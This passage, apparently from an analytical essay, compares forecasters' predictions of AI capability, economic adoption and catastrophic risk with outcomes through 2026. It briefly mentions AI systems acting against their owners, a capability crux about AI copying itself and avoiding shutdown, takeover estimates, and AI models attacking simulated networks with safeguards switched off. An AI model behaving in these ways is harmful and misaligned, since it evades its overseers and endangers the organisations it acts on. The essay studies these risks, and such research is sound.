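They did much worse on computing, where they overestimated one quantity and underestimated another. They expected the fastest supercomputer of 2025 to perform 4.1 × 10¹⁸ operations a second, more than twice the actual 1.8 × 10¹⁸. They expected the largest AI training run to use 2.9 × 10²⁵ operations in total, but the largest known run used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 17 times as many. Both quantities concern computing, but the fastest supercomputer improved slowly while AI companies rapidly increased their spending on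 training. This supports the rival explanation better than anything in the table, because the same skilled people made all these forecasts for the same year. Their success with population deserves less credit, since anyone could have copied the United Nations' projections.

#### Rules that need no forecaster

If accuracy depends mostly on how much a quantity changes, simple rules should do well wherever change is slow. That fits the 2022 tournament, where individual superforecasters and experts did not beat a no-change rule or a trend rule. They still easily beat educated members of the public. The Forecasting Research Institute reports that the public scored 1.82 standard deviations below the median participant, about the distance between the 50th and 3rd percentiles.

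Many of the tournament's questions were about unlikely events or slow-moving quantities. On such questions, a person can add little to a rule's forecast and can easily make it worse by reacting to news. The result shows only that these questions gave people few chances to beat a rule, not that nobody can.

AI revenue was a very different kind of question. The no-change rule would have been far too low for 2025. The trend rule gives about $11 billion if it adds the previous year's increase in dollars, and about $20 billion if it repeats the previous year's growth rate. The $20 billion forecast is closer to the actual $30.4 billion than the $16 billion forecast by the volunteers, a group of enthusiasts.

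For work hours at the end of 2025, repeating the revised starting figure of 4.1% would have been as accurate as the experts' forecast of 4%. The forecast looks respectable mainly because the figure did not grow much over the year.

### When two errors cancel

A forecast of AI's impact can also be right because two errors offset each other. We can model impact as capability multiplied by a conversion rate, the fraction of what AI could do that people put to use. If a forecaster underestimated capability but got impact right, the conversion rate in the forecast must have been too high by the same factor.

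Suppose a forecaster expects that in two years AI will be able to do 10% of an economy's work and that firms will use it for half of that, so the predicted impact is 5% of all work. In fact, AI can do 40% of the work, but firms use it for only an eighth of that, so the impact is again 5%. The forecaster then forecasts year five, again assuming that firms will use AI for half of the work it can do.

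| | Work AI could do | Conversion rate | Work AI does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecast for year 2 | 10% | 1/2 | 5% |
| Outcome in year 2 | 40% | 1/8 | 5% |
| Forecast for year 5 | 15% | 1/2 | 7.5% |
| Year 5 if the rate stays low | 60% | 1/8 | 7.5% |
| Year 5 if the rate recovers | 60% | 1/2 | 30% |

If the conversion rate stays low, the second forecast is right too, and the forecaster's reputation grows. If the rate recovers to the level the forecaster had assumed, the impact is four times the forecast. The earlier record would have given no warning, because checking the impact alone cannot reveal either mistake. The impact could also have quadrupled after year two without any further progress in AI, if firms had learned to use what they already had. A forecaster who had measured both factors would have known that seven-eighths of AI's usable ability was idle and would have taken the possibility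 of a sudden rise seriously.

But the conversion rate is impact divided by capability, so it depends on how one measures capability. A FrontierMath score doesn't measure the share of the economy's work that AI could do. If Patel is right that AI models can't learn on the job, high benchmark scores exaggerate that share. Forecasters who expected weak AI may then have been closer to the truth about useful ability than their benchmark forecasts suggest. There would also be less unused capability for firms to start using, and the danger in the example depends on that capability existing.

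Conditional forecasts can show whether a forecaster made offsetting errors, which a single unconditional forecast of impact can't. In the Forecasting Research Institute's survey on the US economy, the median economist expected generative AI to assist 10.1% of US work hours in 2030. The median forecast was 8.0% if AI progress is slow, 12.9% if it is moderate and 24.2% if it is rapid. If AI reaches the level of the rapid scenario by 2030 and still assists only about 10% of work hours, the unconditional forecast will be almost exactly right, but only because the economists gave too little weight to rapid progress and also overestimated the effect of such capable AI by a factor of 2.4.

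### Where economists disagree

The same survey shows which of the two factors forecasters disagree about more. Cunningham argued in 2025 that people disagree about AI's economic effects mainly because they disagree about how fast AI will improve. Karger and colleagues tested this by splitting the variance of the forecasts into parts. They first fitted a probability distribution to each person's low, middle and high estimates. They then combined these distributions to separate each person's own uncertainty from disagreement between people, both within and across scenarios.

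About 84% of the variance in economists' forecasts of GDP growth to 2030 came from each forecaster's own uncertainty. Disagreement about growth within a given AI scenario accounted for 16.1%, and disagreement about how likely the scenarios are accounted for only 0.3%. For superforecasters, the shares for these two kinds of disagreement were 10.8% and 0.5%. In economists' forecasts of labour force participation in 2050, disagreement about AI's effects accounted for 39.7% of the variance and disagreement about AI progress for 0.2%.

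Economists disagreed about AI progress. A quarter gave the slow scenario less than about a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. But this had little effect on their growth forecasts because few expected even rapid progress to change growth much.

Suppose two economists both expect growth of 2.4% without rapid progress and 3.3% with it. If one gives rapid progress a 7% chance and the other 20%, roughly the lower and upper quartiles in the survey, their overall growth forecasts differ by only 0.12 percentage points. The surveyed economists' median forecasts for growth under rapid progress varied far more, with the middle half ranging from 2.9% to 4.5%.

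The method could have produced the opposite result. In a hypothetical example in the paper, two forecasters expect growth of 6–8% with rapid progress and about 2% without it, and differences between the scenarios account for 89% of the variance. Cunningham could therefore still be right about disputes that include people who expect AI to multiply growth several times over, few of whom seem to have taken part in this survey.

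Some of the disagreement about effects may reflect disagreement about capability. Each scenario combined mental tasks with robotics, so two people could accept the label "rapid" while imagining AI with quite different abilities. Karger and colleagues think this mattered little, because respondents who departed from the scenarios mostly did so in the same way, by assuming faster progress in mental tasks and slower progress in robotics. They are more open to the possibility of status-quo anchoring, in which respondents kept their forecasts of effects too close to the historical data displayed prominently beside each question, whatever they believed about AI.

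The LEAP panel's answers to a shorter version of the survey in February 2026 support the view that beliefs about AI progress hardly affect these forecasts. The panel's median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the figure in the main survey, yet both groups forecast GDP growth of 2.5% a year to 2030. These economists could be badly wrong about the pace of AI and still be right about growth, if they are right that very capable AI would change the economy only modestly by then.

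## Whether slow uptake makes low risk estimates more credible

If very capable AI would change the economy only slowly, it might also be slow to cause a catastrophe. Forecasters disagree widely about how likely such a catastrophe is. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 0.38% chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100, while the median domain expert gave 3%. The superforecasters gave a 2.13% chance that AI would kill more than a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, about half the chance they gave for nuclear weapons.

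One argument for preferring the lower extinction estimate has three steps:

1. Cautious forecasters have judged the spread of AI well.
2. AI cannot cause a catastrophe until it has spread widely.
3. Cautious forecasters are therefore good judges of catastrophic risk too, and their low estimates deserve more trust.

The record on AI adoption is decent but based on few forecasts. The LEAP panel's forecast of work hours has held up, and superforecasters came closest on driverless taxis, but superforecasters have published almost nothing on AI revenue.

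Trusting the superforecasters more also changes the answer less than one might expect. Averaging the two groups' estimates with equal weight gives a 1.7% chance of extinction. Giving the superforecasters 90% of the weight lowers that to 0.6%, still well above their own estimate of 0.38%, because the experts' much higher estimate raises the average. To arrive at 0.38%, one has to be almost certain that the experts have nothing to add.

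### How much adoption each danger needs

Whether catastrophe has to wait for wide adoption depends on the kind of catastrophe.

| Danger | Who has to use AI first | Would surveys of AI use at work give warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Institutions hand control of important decisions or infrastructure to AI | Many firms, agencies and utilities | Mostly |
| A small group uses AI for a biological attack or to break into computer networks | A handful of people | No |
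| AI does the research that produces far more capable AI | A few laboratories | No |

Slow uptake best supports a low risk estimate when the danger depends on institutions handing control to AI. Banks, electricity companies and government agencies might gradually let AI systems control their most important work, and the systems might then fail together or act against their owners' interests. Every step would require an organisation to adopt a new use of AI, and most organisations adopt slowly. California barred Waymo from freeways after mistakes in which the company says nobody was hurt, which suggests that regulators can act well before a disaster. A forecaster who correctly expects slow adoption has a good reason to think this danger is small for the next several years.

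National averages for AI adoption could still be misleading, because one badly chosen AI system in a power grid may matter more for risk than millions of people using chatbots. Armed forces may also hand control to AI sooner than hospitals do.

A bigger problem is that the extinction estimates run to 2100. Factories took about 40 years to get much out of electric motors. If AI takes 40 years from the release of ChatGPT, it will have transformed the economy by about 2062, with almost four decades left in the forecast. Slow adoption is therefore a good reason for a very low estimate of extinction from AI by 2030, which superforecasters put at 0.0001%, but a much weaker reason for a low estimate by 2100. The delay would give people time to find and fix problems, but we can't tell from an adoption forecast how well they would use that time.

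### Misuse by a few people

A criminal gang could do great harm with an AI system that hardly anyone else used. This danger depends on what the system can do, which forecasters have predicted less accurately than adoption.

The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards* reports a survey of 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 top generalist forecasters. Both groups estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic in 2028, accidental or deliberate, that killed more than 100,000 people. The median expert estimate was 0.3%, or 1.5% if AI could match the best of five teams of virologists on a test of laboratory problem-solving. The generalist forecasters gave similar answers.

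Most participants expected AI to reach that level after 2030. OpenAI's o3 model had already reached it by April 2025, within months of the survey. Both groups were therefore wrong by at least five years about a threshold they associated with a fivefold increase in risk. This error about capability leads directly to an error about risk, and slow adoption by businesses does not offset it.

The AI Digest volunteers were far from cautious, but they made a similar mistake when they forecast whether OpenAI would rate its own models as more dangerous by the end of 2025.

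| Category | Change in rating | Median probability | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Autonomy | Low to medium | 65% | Yes |
| Cybersecurity | Low to medium | 60% | Yes |
| Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | Medium to high | 30% | Yes |
| Persuasion | Medium to high | 40% | None, because OpenAI dropped the category |

The average Brier score on the three questions with answers is 0.26, about what a forecaster would get by answering 50% every time, and most of it comes from the biological and chemical category. Epoch AI read the volunteers' reasons and found that many doubted AI could invent a truly new threat, which seems to have been correct. But they also did not expect a model to reach the rating the other way, by giving meaningful help to people with only basic training, and GPT-5.2 seems to have done that. However, OpenAI rates its own models, and a high rating is a judgement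 about what could happen.

#### A laboratory trial that favours the sceptics

Better evidence for the cautious side comes from a randomised trial by Active Site, a nonprofit that evaluates AI in biology. In the trial, 153 novices had eight weeks to complete three basic laboratory tasks. Some had only the internet, while others also had AI models from mid-2025, including some with safeguards removed. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues asked 30 superforecasters, 30 biosecurity experts and 17 virologists to predict the result.

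| Share of novices completing all three tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Virologists' median forecast | 30% | 40% | +10 |
| Superforecasters' median forecast | 8% | 16% | +8 |
| All forecasters' median forecast | 12% | 27% | +15 |
| Result | 6.6% | 5.2% | −1.4 |

AI made no statistically significant difference, and the superforecasters came closest to the success rates with and without it. Most of their advantage came from knowing how rarely novices succeed at laboratory work in either case. They were only slightly closer than the virologists on the effect of AI, because both groups expected a clear benefit. The groups were small, so the ranking could also be partly luck.

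The trial gives fair reason to think that o3 passing the test was a weaker sign of danger than the experts had supposed. Solving problems on paper is different from working with living cells. After learning the trial's result, 26 of the 65 people who answered a second survey lowered their estimate of the risk of a major outbreak, 30 did not change it and nine raised it. The median estimate fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

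The trial is weaker evidence about later models. Forecasters expected the success rate with AI to be 7% if the trial were repeated in 2026 and 11% in 2030, which is slow progress compared with other AI forecasts. They also said their estimate of the outbreak risk would roughly double if AI made novices five times as likely to succeed.

### AI research inside a few laboratories

In Ajeya Cotra's main scenario for catastrophe, AI companies use AI to build better AI. Anthropic's entire staff could use AI for every hour they work without raising the national share of AI-assisted work hours by a tenth of a percentage point. Surveys of the whole economy therefore can't detect this kind of uptake.

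METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) is the most detailed outside assessment of whether Anthropic's AI R&D has sped up. METR's staff spent 11 weeks examining internal data and interviewed about 15 employees, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The public evidence for the estimate that the pace of progress had roughly doubled is an index that combines many benchmarks. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models on this index have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

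Other reasonable ways of analysing the same data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including other developers' models lowers the estimate to 1.4, perhaps because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low or because its models are less tuned to benchmarks. Lorica (2026) also points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence concerns tasks with clear answers. Outsiders cannot check METR's guess that AI causes about 80% of the current acceleration, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

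Doubling overall AI progress takes much more than doubling the speed of researchers. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but had no part in the assessment, illustrates this in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. AI improves through better algorithms and more computing power for training. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, algorithmic progress has to triple to three units for the total to double to four.

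Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiments matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so tripling progress takes nine times as much labour. Cotra estimates that it takes four to nine times as much, then raises her estimate to about ten because faster research uses up the easy ideas sooner. Anthropic's staff informally estimate their own speed-up at about twelvefold, which is consistent with her figure, but METR's first trial with programmers showed that such self-assessments can be very wrong.

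Kwa (2026) bases a separate estimate on Anthropic's code, whose contributors merged eight times as much per day in the second quarter of 2026 as they had from 2021 to 2024. He infers that coding agents alone have more than doubled what a researcher there achieves, assuming that the new code is as good and as concise as the old. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree with his conclusion. Even his lower figure far exceeds any productivity gain visible in the wider economy.

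Few people outside the companies had predicted this. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) writes that METR's own team had not expected substantial acceleration and that Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026. Mowshowitz adds that someone looking only at released models could reasonably have concluded that, apart from one jump, the pace had not changed. A forecaster who waited for the change to appear in public data would have learned of it late.

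The AI Futures Project responded by moving its forecasts earlier. Lifland and colleagues also give a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They tried several methods, and simple extrapolations suggest that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will arrive between mid-2027 and mid-2028. They call for a pause or a deliberate slowdown because they think companies are not on track to make such a system safe. All of this depends heavily on METR's central estimate. The team is still unsure why its earlier model failed, which is a reason to treat the new dates as tentative.

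METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's July models posed a low catastrophic risk, even though it finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for faster research. The threshold is met when progress reaches twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much to research, and AI is plausibly the cause. Anthropic said in an amended securities filing on 10 November that it had met the threshold, based on what it expects from future models.

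Research would end in disaster only if the acceleration continued, the resulting systems pursued harmful goals, and people failed to stop them. Slow diffusion would do little about the first two conditions, but it could still make an AI system easier to stop if the system needed other people's factories, laboratories or weapons to do its damage.

### What believers in slow diffusion can reply

Someone who expects slow diffusion can answer that defenders will have AI too. Banks and software companies can use the same models as criminals to find weaknesses and repair them first. Narayanan and Kapoor also stress defences outside the model, and the biosecurity survey supports their view. In a scenario where AI had given half of non-experts a dangerous laboratory skill, the median expert put the annual risk at 1.25%. The estimate fell to 0.4% if the models were better protected against misuse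 and suppliers of synthetic genetic material were legally required to screen customers and orders.

But defence often requires wider adoption of AI than attack does. One group with a capable model can attack thousands of organisations, each of which has to fix its own systems. If hospitals and town councils take years to adopt AI, as the theory of slow diffusion predicts, they will also take years to adopt AI defences, which increases the danger. Slow uptake does less harm where a few companies can protect everyone. AI developers and suppliers of genetic material can do this, and so can a cloud provider that repairs its software for all its customers at once.

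In computer security, attackers' capabilities can change quickly. The UK AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes tests on simulated company networks. In April 2026 a model completed the institute's attack on a small, weakly defended network for the first time. By December, two OpenAI models had broken into its hardest network in every run they completed. That network had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in, and GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier OpenAI model, had failed every time. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. The quickest took 5 hours 18 minutes and about $50 of computing.

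Sceptics can fairly object that the test favoured the attacker. No security team was watching the network, the institute had switched off the models' safeguards, and a setup error gave the models a head start. An alert team might have noticed the intrusion within those five hours. The result is therefore weak evidence about well-guarded companies and stronger evidence about those with nobody watching at night. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre responded by telling organisations to reassess their resilience now. How soon they do so is also a question of diffusion.

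A short period without a catastrophe is almost no evidence that the risk of a rare one is low. This weakens another argument available to sceptics, that few catastrophes have happened even though AI models have been passing alarming tests since early 2025. Suppose the annual chance of a human-caused epidemic is either the biosecurity experts' 0.3% or their 1.5%. The chance of two years without one is 99.4% at the lower rate and 97.0% at the higher rate, a ratio of only 1.02. It would take about 57 years without an epidemic for the ratio to reach two.

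Smaller harms are more informative because they happen more often. Counting successful attacks on companies before and after such models became available would test the sceptics' reply much sooner than waiting for a catastrophe.

### Whether accuracy carries over to risk

Even if every danger did depend on wide adoption, the argument would hold only if skill at forecasting near-term questions carried over to estimating the risk of catastrophe. The most direct evidence comes from the 2022 tournament, for which the Forecasting Research Institute compared participants' accuracy on the 38 resolved questions with their estimates of various risks by 2100. All the correlations were close to zero and none was statistically significant, so more accurate forecasters were not consistently more or less worried about the long run.

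This counts equally against using a good short-run record to defend low estimates of risk and using the superforecasters' large errors on AI benchmarks to dismiss them. The test was also weak, because thirty-eight questions measure an individual's skill imprecisely, which tends to hide a real correlation. None of the questions was about the use of AI at work, so nobody has yet checked whether people who forecast adoption well hold different views on risk.

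Similarly, the 15 people who best predicted the laboratory trial's results gave a median probability of 0.18% for a major outbreak in 2028, compared with 0.3% for the whole sample. Parry and colleagues describe the differences between more and less accurate forecasters as small. Ten of those 15 were superforecasters, so their lower estimate may reflect the group they belonged to as much as their skill.

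Tournament participants who were best at predicting other people's forecasts also gave the lowest probabilities of AI catastrophe. This result favours the low estimates, since those participants may have better judgement. But predicting opinions is easier for someone who shares the majority's view, and most of the superforecasters thought the risk was low.

Forecasters with good records do not always give low estimates. In 2022, 13 members of Samotsvety, a team of accomplished forecasters, put the chance of a takeover by misaligned AI (AI with goals its makers did not intend) by 2100 at 25%, provided no other catastrophe came first. A takeover need not kill everyone, so the figure is not directly comparable with 0.38%, but the difference in definition alone does not easily explain so large a gap. Superforecasters also disagreed with one another. Their median estimate for extinction by 2030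 was one in a million, but one of them initially put it at 21.9%.

#### Why sceptical forecasters are sceptical

The argument from slow uptake also assumes that cautious forecasters give low risk estimates because they expect slow uptake. The Forecasting Research Institute examined their reasons in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, a study in April and May 2023 that brought together 11 sceptics, nine of them superforecasters, and 11 experts worried about AI. The worried experts came through referrals from the study's funder, Open Philanthropy, and from the effective altruism movement, so they do not represent experts in general.

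The participants spent eight weeks reading, talking and making forecasts. The sceptics' median estimate of the chance of an existential catastrophe from AI by 2100, meaning extinction or a permanent collapse of civilisation, rose from 0.10% to 0.12%. The worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. Both groups could summarise the other side's arguments well, so misunderstanding was not the main reason they still disagreed.

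The researchers then searched for cruxes, questions whose answers by 2030 would change people's estimates the most. The near-term economic effects of AI were not a strong crux. If the sceptics' low estimates rested mainly on slow economic change, they should have expected news of unexpectedly fast change to raise those estimates a lot, and they did not. Accurate forecasts of work hours or productivity therefore support a belief that the sceptics did not think was very important to the risk.

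One of the strongest cruxes was whether METR or a similar group would find dangerous capabilities in AI, such as the ability to copy itself without help and avoid shutdown. Even so, learning the answer was expected to shrink the gap between the typical sceptic's risk estimate and the typical worried expert's only from 22.7 percentage points to 21.5. Sceptics gave little weight to long theoretical arguments and said that real demonstrations would change their minds. The network tests of 2026 are roughly this kind of demonstration, though of a different ability.

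The sceptics did assume that the world usually changes slowly, but they applied that assumption over a much longer period than any adoption forecast covers. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that AI would surpass people at nearly all economically valuable thinking by 2100, but they differed over what would follow. The worried group's median date for AI to replace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045, and the sceptics' was 2450. Evidence about office software in the 2020s can give little support to a forecast of a centuries-long delay.

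The sceptics gave a 30% chance that AI would severely harm humanity within the next thousand years, close to the worried group's 40%. Severe harm included extinction, a halving of the population and widespread misery. So the sceptics' low figure for 2100 is mostly a claim about timing. They did not find that figure reassuring, either, and one of them wrote, "I think for us a 1% risk is a high risk."

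#### Superforecasters have since changed their minds about AI

The estimate of 0.38% dates from before ChatGPT, and superforecasters now expect much more from AI. The LEAP panel rates AI's likely importance by 2040 on forecaster Nate Silver's scale, which puts credit cards at level 7, electricity at 8, agriculture at 9 and the rise of humans at 10. Superforecasters' average rating rose from 7.50 in the summer of 2025 to 7.89 in the spring of 2026, slightly above the experts' initial average of 7.86. In 2025 the largest group of superforecasters thought AI would most likely be a "technology of the decade", like credit cards. By 2026 the largest group expected it to rank with electricity. On average, superforecasters gave a 31.5% chance that AI would matter at least as much as agriculture.

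Superforecasters may have come to see AI as more important without becoming more afraid of it. In the same survey, the Forecasting Research Institute found that 70% of superforecasters expected AI to be good for the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 58% of experts.

Their tournament answers allow a rough estimate of how much the change should matter. Superforecasters more than quadrupled their estimate of extinction risk, to at least 1.5%, when assuming that AGI or similarly transformative AI would arrive by 2070. They gave AGI a 13% chance of arriving by that date. Their overall risk estimate was 0.38%, which implies a risk of about 0.2% if AGI did not arrive by 2070. The LEAP superforecasters' answers in 2026 imply at least a 40% chance of AGI by 2070. Replacing 13% with 40% raises the overall estimate of extinction risk to about 0.7%.

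This calculation mixes two groups and two definitions of AGI, and medians do not combine exactly, so only the rough size of the result is meaningful. Correcting the superforecasters' dates for AGI nearly doubles their estimate but leaves it at about a quarter of the experts' 3%. Most of the remaining gap comes from disagreement about what would happen after AGI arrived, and no forecast about that has reached its resolution date yet.
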